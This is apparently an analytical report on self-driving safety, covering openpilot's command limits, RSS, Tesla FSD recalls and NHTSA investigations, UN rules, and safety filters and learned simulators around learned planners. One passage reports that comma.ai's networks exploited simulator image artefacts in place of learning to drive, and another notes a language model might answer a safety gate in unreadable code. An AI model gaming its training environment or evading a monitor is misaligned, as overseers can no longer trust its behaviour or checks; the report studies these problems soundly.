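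comma.ai's documentation page *Safety* reduces the design to two requirements. The driver must always be able to retake control immediately, and the car must not change its trajectory too quickly for the driver to react. For the second, the company follows two international standards for driver assistance. It says their sideways limits work out at 0.9 seconds of maximum actuation to move the car one metre off course.

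If the sideways acceleration were constant, it would be $2\times1/0.9^2$, or about 2.5 metres per second squared, and the car would be moving sideways at 2.2 metres per second by the end of the metre. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 85 centimetres of room on each side. A faulty network could therefore put the wheels over the line in under a second without exceeding the limit, so the limit only gives an alert driver a moment to take the wheel.

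comma.ai is open about this dependence. It writes that in a Level 2 system doing nothing is always a safe option, and that drivers must never rely on the car to take or maintain an action. RSS takes the opposite view of inaction. When the gap becomes too short, the proper response is to brake, and a car that does nothing is responsible for the crash that follows. If the limit on braking were lower than $b_{\min}$, it could even prevent the car from making the proper response. In the five openpilot crashes that NHTSA is investigating, the panda could have worked exactly as designed every time, because a ban on abrupt movements never makes a car brake for a stationary lorry.

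openpilot's limits are easy to check. A rule such as "never send a steering command above this value" applies only to the messages that leave the device, so an engineer can test it without a model of the road. According to comma.ai, none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network, so the company could replace its planner piece by piece without changing the firmware. comma.ai doesn't let outsiders who alter the safety code use the openpilot trademark, and it requires their versions to keep and pass the full set of safety tests. But concluding that the car is safe because its commands are within limits requires an assumption about the human driver.

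The table compares what the companies say about their checks. "Override" refers to overruling the learned driver.

| Developer | What is checked | Hand-written or learned | Can it override? | Proof offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Physical limits, traffic law, risk of collision | Hard constraints, with learned techniques in the checker | Yes, as a "hard backstop" | None |
| NVIDIA, in the Mercedes CLA | "Defined safety parameters", not listed | Described as classical | Implied, method not explained | None, though NVIDIA calls the stack safety-certified |
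| Aurora, in 2024 | Red lights, roadway, no new collisions, feasible motion | Hand-written invariants, with mostly learned ranking | Yes, through the choice of trajectory | None |
| GM | Physics, drivable space, safety margins | Described as analytical | Acts on trajectories, method not explained | None |
| Mobileye | RSS | Hand-written | Said to keep decisions within its limits | For the rules, but not for a whole car |
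| openpilot | Human takeover, abrupt movements | Hand-written | Yes, by blocking or limiting commands | None, but the code is public |

Tesla and Wayve disclose too little to fill a row in the table. Axios groups them with the Canadian company Waabi as developers of networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, but that description doesn't cover what surrounds the network. Wayve's "safety expert sub-system" appears only as a label on a diagram. Tesla has described how it trained its cars to obey stop signs, but it has not described a separate check on the cars' plans.

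### The rolling stop, before and after learning

Tesla's treatment of stop signs is the best-documented case of a rule passing from code into training. In October 2020 the company gave testers of its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software a function that let the car roll through junctions where every road has a stop sign. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for it:

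1. The user had enabled the function.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 miles per hour, or 2.5 metres per second.
4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. Visibility was sufficient.
7. Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less.

If any condition was not met, the car came to a complete stop. Tesla discussed the function with NHTSA at two meetings in January 2022, then recalled all 53,822 affected cars and disabled it with an over-the-air update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the function.

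Tesla's hand-written rule was designed to break the law, so a specification can be explicit and still be bad. Conditions 4 and 5 also depended on what the car's perception detected. But the regulator could discuss the exact function with Tesla, and switching it off completely fixed the problem with that function. Other problems with stop signs remained. In February 2023, still before version 12, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars because FSD could behave unsafely around junctions, for example by not stopping completely or by driving straight on from a turn-only lane (Fortune, 2023).

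Version 12, which rolled over the line in the August 2023 demonstration, had no such list of conditions to consult, so an observer can only count how often it rolls. If a car makes 3,000 representative stops without rolling, the observer can be 95% confident that it rolls at fewer than one stop in a thousand. Tesla would have to repeat the count after any retraining that might have changed this behaviour.

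### Red lights and the limits of a recall

Kothari also describes how the car almost jumped a red light in that demonstration before Musk intervened. Two years later, NHTSA opened an investigation, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covering about 2.88 million Teslas. It listed 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires, with 23 people injured and none killed. In six of the crashes, the car had entered a junction against a red light.

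At least some of those cars had first come to a complete stop, so they obeyed the rule to stop at a red light but broke the separate rule to stay stopped until it turns green. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where NHTSA understands that Tesla has since taken action. Fixing junctions one at a time would be the whack-a-mole that Urmson predicted, although Tesla may have changed something more general. Other reports describe cars that entered oncoming lanes or drove straight on from turn-only lanes, as in the 2023 recall.

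Many of these incidents are drivers' complaints, and the summary doesn't give the number of miles driven, so they can't establish whether the learned planner breaks more rules than the hand-written one did. They do show that regulators hold the learned planner to rules that its developers may not have written into it.

Holding FSD to traffic law is legally awkward because it is a Level 2 system, which leaves the human driver responsible for obeying the law. NHTSA is therefore examining whether the software acts too suddenly for anyone to supervise it. Openpilot's limits also depend on the assumption that an attentive human can supervise the system.

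The investigation has moved slowly. *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott) reports that NHTSA's count had risen to 62 complaints by December 2025 and that Tesla got until 23 February 2026 to answer the agency's questions. A separate investigation, into how FSD copes with glare, fog and dust, has gone further. *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) reports that in March 2026 NHTSA raised it to an engineering analysis of 3.2 million cars, a step the agency must take before it can seek a recall. NHTSA counted nine crashes in that investigation, one of them fatal. The investigation concerns whether the car notices that it can't see, and if it doesn't, a traffic rule in the planner would not help.

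Outsiders can learn little from the files on the low-visibility investigation. Nearly all of the 55 documents on its page were either fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) reported further deaths in cars with Tesla's driver assistance engaged. Autopilot and FSD are different products, and a report that one of them was on doesn't establish that it caused the crash.

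In a driverless car, the software has to keep to the speed limit itself. In October 2026, NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, of which there are about 1,000, speed in active school zones (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The petitioner supplied links to three videos, and NHTSA has not yet decided whether to investigate further. A speed limit is one of the easiest rules to write as an inequality, but the car must also know that the school zone is active.

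US vehicle standards deal largely with equipment. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) opened an audit in September 2026 of how Tesla certified its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA is asking, among other things, how far the certification relied on treating some standards as inapplicable. Tesla issued the certification without prior federal approval of how the car drives.

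### An equation for cut-ins

Under UN rules, an authority must approve an automated lane-keeping system before the manufacturer can sell it. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that drive at up to 130 kilometres an hour on roads without pedestrians or oncoming traffic. It requires them to obey the traffic rules of the country they are in, and it contains an equation for a car cutting in, the event that opened this report.

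Let $v_{rel}$ be the speed at which the automated vehicle is closing on the other car. The time to collision, TTC, is the gap divided by $v_{rel}$, measured when the other car's front tyre is 30 centimetres over the lane line. The system must avoid a collision whenever

$$TTC > \frac{v_{rel}}{2\times6} + 0.35$$

The 6 is a braking rate in metres per second squared, and the 0.35 is the delay, in seconds, before full braking. Suppose the automated vehicle is travelling at 30 metres per second and the other car at 20, so $v_{rel}$ is 10. The right-hand side is $10/12 + 0.35 = 1.18$ seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 11.8 metres. The vehicle closes 3.5 metres during the delay and another 8.3 while it brakes to the other car's speed. The system must therefore avoid hitting a car that comes in 15 metres ahead. At 10 metres, it is no longer required to avoid a collision, but it must keep trying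 to reduce the danger.

This duty applies only if the other car keeps its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. For the original example, with the other car at 27 metres per second, the UN equation gives a gap of 1.8 metres, whereas RSS requires 89.8. The gaps differ because the UN equation marks the point beyond which a crash is excusable if the other car doesn't brake, while RSS calculates how much room the follower needs in case it does.

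Another clause of the regulation requires the system to avoid hitting a leading vehicle that brakes with its full performance, unless that vehicle has just cut in and left less than the minimum following distance. RSS excuses the follower in much the same way, but the regulation is stricter about the car ahead because the manufacturer can't choose a $b_{\max}$ that some cars exceed. At 60 kilometres an hour, the regulation's minimum distance is 26.7 metres. RSS gives 30.2 metres if the follower brakes at 4 metres per second squared and 17.2 metres if it brakes at 6.

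The regulation applies to learned and hand-written planners alike, because it sets out what the vehicle must do on the road, not how its software must work. Manufacturers demonstrate compliance through an audit, track tests and drives on public roads, which can cover only some of the possible cut-ins. The equation, however, is already in a form a verifier could use. It combines a specification, no collision, with a small world model that regulators wrote by hand, in which the other car holds its speed.

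In June 2026 the UN forum responsible for vehicle regulations adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and manufacturers must show that it complies with traffic rules through simulation, track tests and real-world trials. They must also have an audited safety-management system and monitor their vehicles after deployment. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the approach as built around a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for its use. A formal proof could be part of that evidence, but neither account mentions a requirement for one.

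The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* adds that the rules exclude assisted systems, so they don't apply to openpilot or supervised FSD. It quotes a UN official who expects the rules to enter into force in January 2027. WAM put that date about a month after adoption, but the named official is probably more reliable. The United States and China also backed the rules, under an agreement that doesn't oblige countries to recognise one another's approvals.

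### Where the rules went

Learning removed many instructions for choosing a manoeuvre, such as Tesla's roundabout code and Motional's planning rules, but far fewer requirements. Tesla removed its rolling-stop function entirely, but that followed talks with a regulator and came a year and a half before it demonstrated version 12.

Other requirements moved into training. Tesla's network has now learned to come to a full stop, and Motional's traffic rules are terms in a reward. An engineer can still read the reward, but the finished car has only a learned tendency to follow the rules.

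The explicit rules that remain mostly set limits and leave the choice of manoeuvre to the planner. Aurora's red-light invariant, Mobileye's RSS and openpilot's command limits all work this way. Traffic law also binds the car or its driver, whatever the software. These examples suggest that learned planning and explicit specifications can coexist. However, most of the evidence comes from companies describing their own products, and Tesla, which has FSD in millions of cars, has not described a comparable onboard check.

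A car can have an explicit rule and still be unable to apply it. Bagnell notes that Aurora can write "don't depart the roadway" only if its software has a meaningful notion of a roadway. In a car with learned perception, a neural network has to locate the roadway.

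## Can a formal rule be enforced on a learned planner?

A program that checks the RSS distance to the car ahead needs the vehicle's own speed, the other car's speed, the gap between them, and whether they share a lane. Wheel sensors supply the vehicle's own speed. The other three inputs describe the scene, and a network that turns camera pixels straight into steering commands doesn't have to produce any of them in a form that another program can read. For example, it could brake for a car at the right moment without computing a distance in metres.

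Some rules can be enforced without machine learning. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of an AI-controlled drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a set block of airspace. Engineers can enforce that limit with an ordinary navigation system that tracks the drone's position. openpilot's limits on its own commands are similar. But a rule about other road users needs a scene model, and in a car with learned perception, a neural network builds that model. Bloomfield and Rushby write that "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model". Even if engineers proved the checking code correct, they could still have no strong reason to believe its results.

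### Where the distances could come from

The least demanding option is to make the driving network output what it detects, which takes extra training but no extra sensors. Waymo's structured outputs do this, and according to Waymo, the decoder that generates the car's trajectory also generates signals for validating trajectories. But if the shared encoder misses a pedestrian, neither the plan nor the check will account for her. Bloomfield and Rushby make this criticism of RSS and of REDriver, a similar scheme that tests planned trajectories against Chinese traffic law. They describe both as checking for bad actions while taking the planner's scene model as given.

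Structured outputs can also differ from the information the planner uses. The planner works from learned vectors, and the readable object list is a separate output of the same network. The list might therefore show an empty road while the planner is correctly braking for something, or include a nonexistent car that makes the checker reject a good plan.

A developer could instead give the checker its own perception software, running on the same sensors. Its task can be simpler than that of the planner's perception software, which has to distinguish a cyclist from a pedestrian and detect where each is looking. The checker's software could just detect that something is there and draw an oversized box around it. Running a second system takes more computing power, and the two will sometimes disagree. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, the primary system recognises a cardboard box and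 prepares to drive over it, while the emergency backup detects an unknown obstruction and brakes hard.

The protection the second system adds depends on how often both fail together. Suppose each misses an obstacle once in 10,000 encounters. If the failures are independent, both miss it once in 100 million. But if just 1% of the first system's failures happen in scenes that also defeat the second, both miss it once in a million, a hundred times as often. Bloomfield and Rushby think independence can't feasibly be validated, and they see no strong reason to expect it, because some scenes are hard for any perception system. Engineers of conventional critical systems typically aim for less than one failure in a billion demands. Showing that by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion demands without a failure.

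Merging several sources into one scene model can introduce new errors. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The radar classified her as a vehicle, then the lidar classified her as "other". The label alternated between the two for about a second, then changed to bicycle, to unknown and back to bicycle. The tracker never established where she was heading. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a particularly poor way to combine sensors. They say that developers now use better methods, but that nobody knows how to provide assurance for those either.

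An independent sensor, such as a forward radar that is wired to the brakes and uses no machine learning, shares the fewest failures with the planner. It is also the crudest backup, because it brakes late and hard and covers only some kinds of crash. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency braking helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways ones at junctions. The planner also has to anticipate when the backup will brake, and may have to give up a safe manoeuvre that would trigger it.

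Bloomfield and Rushby prefer designs that combine these options in layers, as nuclear power stations do. In a power station, a control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range, and a shutdown system stops it if the others fail. In a car, the layers would be a learned driver, a second learned system dedicated to safety, and a simple conventional backup. The safety case depends on the backup. The middle layer mainly serves to keep emergency braking rare enough for passengers to tolerate. They also suggest several backups for different settings, such as radar with emergency braking in dense traffic, and longer-range cameras with speed control on motorways.

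### A five-metre error

With the parameters used earlier, two cars travelling at 25 metres per second need a gap of 58.2 metres. If the perception system reports that gap when the true gap is 53.2 metres, the program calculates correctly and the test passes, even though the cars are 5 metres too close.

The car in front now brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the assumed maximum. The follower makes full use of its response time and then brakes at 4, as RSS permits. It needs 97.25 metres to stop and has only 92.25, so it reaches the stationary car with 5 metres of braking still to do. Its speed at that point is

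$$\sqrt{2\times4\times5}\approx 6.3 \text{ metres per second}$$

or about 23 kilometres an hour. The other driver broke none of the assumptions, and the proof contains no mistake.

Errors in speed also matter. If the car in front is doing 23 metres per second and the perception system reports 25, the calculated gap is 6 metres shorter than the 64.2 metres required.

If engineers know that the distance error never exceeds 5 metres, they can add 5 metres to the required gap and the proof holds again, though the car will drive more cautiously. But that bound is a claim about a neural network, and they have to support it with test data. The margin doesn't help when the network fails to detect a car, because there is no measured distance to compare with the required gap.

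### Propose, test, accept or fall back

If the checker has usable inputs, it can run between the planner and the controls, repeating a short cycle many times a second. Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 25 metres per second, 60 metres behind a car moving at the same speed, and its learned planner outputs a plan to speed up.

1. The planner proposes a trajectory that reaches 27 metres per second one second from now.
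2. The checker works out the result. The vehicle would be 59 metres behind the other car, and at the new speed RSS requires 72.7 metres, so the trajectory fails.
3. The checker rejects the trajectory and tests another. Holding 25 metres per second keeps the gap at 60 metres, which passes. If no candidate passes, a fallback takes over, for instance by braking.

Vitelli and colleagues had already put a rule-based fallback layer around a learned planner in 2021, in a system called SafetyNet.

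The choice of test affects which unsafe plans a checker rejects. A checker that looks only for a collision within the next two seconds would approve a plan to travel at 25 metres per second, 40 metres behind another car, even though the vehicle could not stop in time if the car ahead braked hard.

The simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, combines an advanced controller, which can be a network that nobody knows how to verify, with a baseline controller that is simple enough to verify. A decision module switches between them. Let $R$ be the set of situations from which the baseline controller can avoid a collision, as long as other road users keep within assumed limits. The decision module lets the advanced controller's command through only if every situation that could follow is also in $R$. Otherwise the baseline controller takes over while the vehicle is still in $R$ and can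 avoid a collision.

This argument holds for any advanced controller. It also applies to RSS, where the proper response is the baseline controller and having a safe gap corresponds to being in $R$. However, the decision module must correctly identify the situation the vehicle is in.

Other filters adjust commands where a simplex switch would reject them. Many of these use a control barrier function, a quantity $h$ that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. As *SafeFlowMatcher* (2025) explains, the filter finds the smallest change to the proposed command that keeps the system inside the set. A common condition is

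$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a constant that the engineer chooses. Let $h$ be the number of metres by which the gap exceeds the required one, and let $\alpha$ be 0.5 per second. With 10 metres to spare, the margin may shrink by up to 5 metres per second. With 2 metres to spare it may shrink by 1, and at zero it may not shrink at all.

The method fails if no available command meets the condition, for example because the brakes are too weak. *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* (2026) deals with this by planning over a finite period and requiring the predicted motion to end in a set of states where a backup is safe, much as simplex does.

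### Filters around learned drivers

The clearest results come from small simulations. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) tested such a filter on a deliberately undertrained reinforcement-learning policy, with five 30-second runs in each of four traffic scenarios. The policy caused an average of 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 collisions in the four scenarios without the filter, and none with it.

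*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) simulated an intersection with three, four or five vehicles. Without the filter, the controller had collisions in 4, 12 and 15 of 100 cases respectively. The filter prevented all of them, but it also intervened in some cases that would have ended safely. The vehicles followed fixed paths, so the filter only had to change their speeds. In both studies the filter could presumably read everyone's exact position from the simulator, which a car on the road can't do.

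Filters that rely on a learned planner's own picture of the scene have done less well. In *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) left an end-to-end planner called VAD unchanged and worked on its output. Their software treats VAD's trajectory as a draft and develops alternatives from eight starting points, such as braking or moving sideways, using equations of motion and a score that rewards progress. It then draws boxes around the vehicle and around where VAD predicts each road user will be, and discards any trajectory that brings the vehicle's box too close to another. The vehicle follows the best remaining trajectory, or the centre of its route if none remains. A separate rule limits its speed according to radar readings of the distance ahead.

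Collisions fell from 117 to 97 on the 220 routes of Bench2Drive, a benchmark that runs in the driving simulator CARLA. VAD also completed more of its routes, 71.5% on average instead of 55.7%, so collisions per kilometre fell by more, roughly 35% if the routes are of similar length. Some of the extra progress probably came from the scoring, which pushes VAD forward when it would otherwise tend to stall.

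Hu and colleagues also tested a stricter version of their filter, which normally considers only the most probable future for each road user. When they required clearance from every future with a probability of at least 10%, the share of moments with no acceptable trajectory rose from 11.2% to 22.6%. RSS does not consider probability and always allows for the vehicle ahead braking fully, so it might leave a planner with even fewer options in dense traffic.

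*BridgeGuard* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds the correction into a diffusion planner, nudging the trajectory away from obstacles each time the planner removes some noise from it. Qiu and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this process ends in the safe set with probability 1, but say the proof doesn't directly extend to the version they ran, which takes discrete steps and uses a neural network to estimate where the obstacles are.

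In *Causal Scene Narration* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a crude filter made LMDrive much worse at driving. LMDrive is a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and written instructions into driving actions. The filter applied the emergency brake whenever the time to collision fell below two seconds, a standard threshold in collision-warning research. It braked so often for no reason that the car kept stopping until the simulator ended the route. The score for avoiding infractions also fell, from 0.754 to 0.658.

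Li and colleagues also tried a simplex monitor, designed to hand control to a rule-based driver if the model's path didn't match the turn instruction or the car got stuck. The monitor never intervened in 96 logged runs, yet in one configuration it lowered the driving score. The software around it also always capped steering at 80% of its range. The cap had little effect until the researchers improved the model's written input by linking hazards to the planned manoeuvre, for instance by telling it to turn left but yield to a pedestrian. The model then began to steer earlier and more sharply around hazards. A fixed limit on commands is easy to verify, but this one cut those manoeuvres short.

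The table compares each driver with and without its filter. The driving score is route completion reduced by penalties for infractions. The experiments used different routes and measures, so only results in the same row can be compared.

| Learned driver | Filter | Progress | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | Candidate test by Hu and colleagues | Route completion 55.69% → 71.51% | 42.26 → 55.89 |
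| DiffusionDrive, adapted | BridgeGuard | Success rate 58.18% → 74.09% | 80.79 → 90.46 |
| BridgeDrive | BridgeGuard | Success rate 74.99% → 76.36% | 87.99 → 90.88 |
| LMDrive, fine-tuned | Two-second emergency brake | Route completion 44.9% → 33.7% | 32.49 → 22.02 |
| LMDrive, fine-tuned, with better text | Simplex monitor with steering cap | Route completion 51.9% → 48.6% | 40.45 → 35.74 |

A filter also cannot give a driver skills it lacks. *GuardAD* (2026) put a logic-based guard around a driver built on a language model and raised its route success rate from 8.46% to 12.32%, so the driver still failed on about seven out of eight routes.

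Interventions can also put a learned planner in situations missing from its training data. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes this problem in robots that handle objects, where a filter's correction can leave the robot in a situation its training demonstrations didn't cover. The paper proposes collecting more varied demonstrations. A planner trained on ordinary human driving may have the same problem, since its recordings contain few cases in which something overruled the driver halfway through a lane change.

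None of these filters used the RSS distance. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did build on RSS, but it constrained a model predictive controller, the hand-designed kind that comma.ai has been removing, rather than a learned planner. Its learned component is a vision-language model that sets the parameters for the controller's limits. Every two seconds, the model labels the road surface, weather, time of day and lighting from the front camera image. Fixed formulas turn these labels into values for grip and visibility, which determine the limits. The system completed every trial in simulated bad weather.

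Classifying the road surface with a neural network is one way for a car to choose its RSS parameters, but the safety proof then depends again on a neural network being correct. The model can label the road only as dry, wet or snowy, so it would have to give black ice one of those labels, and the RSS limits would then assume more grip than the tyres have.

### The argument over gating

In *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, David Manheim accepts that nobody can formally verify the neural networks in self-driving cars. He suggests letting an unsafe AI drive while simpler, provably safe code restricts its output to what RSS allows. He says this wouldn't make the AI a good driver, only keep it in a "provably safe box". He also mentions training a simpler, interpretable model to copy the network and verifying the copy instead.

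A commenter replied that the gate would either restrict the network so much that the car couldn't drive well or allow actions that nobody could prove were safe.

Manheim agreed that this was the hardest part of his proposal and had unsolved problems, but he didn't think they were unsolvable. He said the duty to take evasive action is the hardest RSS rule to enforce, but the guarantee of not being at fault doesn't generally depend on it. Right of way is simple if the car correctly detects that it applies, and changing lanes follows a simple distance formula. Otherwise, the gate essentially has to limit speed, which is easy to check.

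The experiments give the commenter some support. The two-second brake severely impaired LMDrive's driving, and BridgeGuard kept its planner driving well but without a proof that covers the system in use. But a gate can leave a car able to drive, since Waymo runs a separate check on every trajectory in cars that carry passengers. Waymo hasn't published a proof that the trajectories it accepts are safe. Manheim's answer is convincing about the checking code, but it requires that the car "correctly detects" the situation, which leaves the harder half of the problem to perception.

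Another commenter doubted that a gate could work on a language model, which might answer in a code that the gate can't read. Manheim replied that a gate could reject anything unintelligible. This problem is much smaller for a driving planner, because its output is a short list of positions and speeds.

Tom Dietterich objected that failure rates for the sensors are not enough, because a perception system must also estimate its own uncertainty so that the car can slow down when that uncertainty is high. He considers this problem solved for noise in familiar kinds of scene but not for unfamiliar objects. To detect something new, software compares the network's internal encoding of it with the encodings of known things, which works only if the network encodes the two differently. Dietterich believes that nobody can guarantee this. A network that has never had to distinguish a kangaroo from a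 bush might encode them alike. Even if the car detects the kangaroo, it must still allow for where the animal might jump.

Manheim denied that such gaps affect his narrower claim about not causing accidents. He gave an example from computer security, where a proof that a program has no buffer overflows is useful even though it can't stop someone from tricking an employee into revealing a password.

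The comparison works for a pedestrian who runs out illegally, but less well for an object the car fails to recognise. If the car hits a stationary scooter of a new design because its network misclassified the scooter as a shadow, the car caused the crash, even by Manheim's definition. Every sensor may have worked, so a table of sensor failure rates wouldn't include the error.

Dietterich also argued that engineers have to keep a system safe after they deploy it, by watching for near misses and correcting the design. He added that budget cuts and staff turnover are often the biggest threat to that work. A runtime check can help engineers monitor a deployed system even if its inputs are too uncertain for a proof. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest recording how often a car breaks a minor limit, such as staying one metre away from pedestrians. If one car breaks the limit unusually often, its sensors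 may be dirty or faulty. If the whole fleet does, there is probably a flaw in the design or in the argument that it is safe.

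## Did learning replace the models used to train and test drivers?

Most of the experiments with filters ran in simulators. A simulator, like a formal world model, describes what happens next, so it resembles one more closely than a planner does. comma.ai built its first training simulator by hand and has now replaced it with a learned one.

### Redrawing the recording

A network that only copies recorded driving tends to drift off course. A human driver who is 10 centimetres off the centre of a long straight lane will most likely carry on straight, so the network does the same and never corrects the error. To learn to steer back, the network needs training on views of the road from positions where the human never drove.

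openpilot's hand-built simulator produced such views from real recordings by reprojection. The software takes a recorded image and an estimate of the distance to every point in it. It then calculates where each point would appear if the camera had been, say, half a metre further left, and fills in whatever the original camera couldn't see. During training, the simulator pushed the car off the human's path, redrew the images to match, and taught the network to steer back.

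comma.ai published a research paper on its simulators and a companion post with the same title, *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, which lists the problems with this method. It assumes a static scene, so if the learned driver swerves towards a neighbouring car, the driver of that car doesn't react. Errors in the distance estimates and the filled-in gaps leave visible artefacts, and reflections and lighting look wrong, especially at night. To keep the artefacts small, comma.ai usually limited the simulated car to positions within four metres of the recorded one.

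The networks also learned to rely on flaws in the simulated images. When the simulated car was exactly on the human's path, the software didn't need to redraw the image, so it was clean. The further the car strayed, the more distorted the image became, in a way that depended on the direction. A network could therefore use the distortion to steer back without learning anything about roads. It recovered from every push in the simulator, but real images have no such distortion, so on a real road it behaved as if it were already on the ideal path and never corrected itself.

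comma.ai's remedy was to limit how much the vision part of the network could pass on to the part that chooses the path. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, describe a bottleneck of about 700 bits, which would hold fewer than 90 characters of plain text. The idea is that training will use the limited space for the road and leave out the artefacts. This worked well enough for comma.ai to ship the resulting networks, but *openpilot 0.11* recalls that every attempt to improve the driving network risked more cheating.

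### A simulator learned from video

In release 0.10, comma.ai used a learned model to plan the path back to the human's route, but it still used geometry to redraw the images. Release 0.11 generates the images with a neural network as well. The network has 2 billion parameters, and comma.ai trained it on 2.5 million minutes of driving video.

A smaller network first compresses each pair of camera images, one narrow and one wide, into about 16,000 numbers, a twelfth of the original amount. The simulator then works on these compressed frames, five for each second of driving. A training run goes roughly like this:

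1. The simulator receives two seconds of recorded video and one second of video from later in the same drive.
2. The latest version of the driving network chooses how to steer and accelerate. The training software adds errors such as steering lag, so that the car strays.
3. The simulator generates the next frame as the cameras would see it from the car's new position. It also predicts the path the car should take from there.
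4. After up to seven seconds of this, the driving network learns to choose the actions that the simulator suggested.

The simulator needs the second of video from the future. Without it, the simulator has the same weakness as a network that copies human driving, because nothing makes it bring a straying car back. comma.ai demonstrated this by commanding a half-metre shift to the left. The simulator given future frames generated a return to the human driver's path.

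This makes the simulator a good tool for teaching recovery but an odd one for studying crashes. Every simulated drive heads towards a place that a human driver actually reached, even if the learned driver does something that would have made reaching it impossible.

The learned simulator also reproduces the car's own movement less exactly than the old one. Geometry can shift the view exactly one metre to the right, though with artefacts, whereas the network follows a command to move one metre only approximately. comma.ai measures this error with another network that estimates, from the generated video, how far the camera appears to have moved.

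Some hand-written physics may remain even here. The simulator takes a change of position as input, not a steering wheel angle, so something must first calculate where a steering command moves the car. Goff and colleagues kept a separate vehicle model for this.

comma.ai trained driving networks in both reprojective and learned simulators, and both kinds produced networks that could drive. It tested the networks in closed loop in MetaDrive, another hand-built simulator, and then in cars running openpilot. Conventional adaptive cruise control still set the speed on the road, so the road results are about steering. Using MetaDrive meant relying on hand-written code to test a driver trained in a learned simulator. This was sensible because a network that has learned to exploit one simulator's flaws is less likely to perform well in a different one.

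The 2025 comparison is stronger evidence that a learned simulator works than that it works better than the alternative. The case that it works better came with release 0.11, in which a wider range of simulated speeds led to steadier highway driving. comma.ai also expects the learned simulator to keep improving as it adds data and computing power, and reports that the generated images have already improved in this way.

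The company argues, more speculatively, that the new driving networks won't exploit the learned simulator as long as they are smaller than it is. But a small network can still learn a simple cue, as the earlier ones did with distorted images, so the argument holds only if the simulator also produces no such cues.

Even so, this is a clear case of a learned world model replacing a hand-built one, and a better example of learning displacing formal models than any planner. People had used 3D geometry to write the old simulator's explicit rules for how a car's movement changes what its cameras see. But the simulator was built to produce useful training images, and it could do that even if it was badly wrong about neighbouring drivers.

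### Simulators that keep track of objects

Other developers have combined learned simulation with explicit descriptions of the scene. In December 2025, Waymo described a simulator that keeps a compact, structured record of the world, including road users and traffic lights. Generative networks turn that record into artificial camera and lidar data. Engineers can change the weather or the time of day with a text prompt.

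A program can calculate from a structured record whether two cars touched. But the 16,000 numbers that describe a frame in openpilot's simulator have no assigned meaning, so a person or another network has to interpret the generated picture to tell whether the cars collided.

The newer Waymo World Model relies more heavily on learning. Waymo (2026) built it on Genie 3, a general-purpose Google DeepMind model, trained on a very large collection of videos, that generates interactive 3D environments. Waymo then trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can control the simulation with driving commands or text, or by setting the road layout, traffic lights and behaviour of other road users. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's own sensors would have recorded.

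Waymo's simulated scenes include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant. The company says that what Genie learned from videos lets it simulate situations its fleet has never observed. But this means Waymo has no fleet recordings of those situations to check the simulation against. A generated elephant can look right and still move or reflect laser pulses unrealistically.

*World Engine* (2026) describes a simulator with more hand-built structure. The simulator first runs a trained driver through recorded scenes, with vehicles represented as simple boxes, and selects the scenes in which the driver crashes or leaves the road. It then rebuilds each selected scene in three dimensions, with every vehicle and pedestrian as a separate object that it can move or remove. A diffusion model generates the behaviour of the surrounding traffic, and engineers can make near-collisions more likely.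 They can also have some vehicles repeat their recorded movements and others follow the hand-written Intelligent Driver Model. The simulator can generate hundreds of variations from one dangerous scene.

In its announcement, Waymo criticises reconstruction methods of this kind because the images break down when the simulated car strays too far from the recorded route. Fully generated simulation avoids that problem, but anything the cameras never saw is invented. Developers seem to be choosing between the two according to the task, and both increasingly use learned parts.

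### Do simulated failures predict real ones?

A simulator can be useful for training drivers even if it doesn't test them reliably. For the test to be reliable, drivers that would fail on the road must also fail in the simulator, preferably in the same situations.

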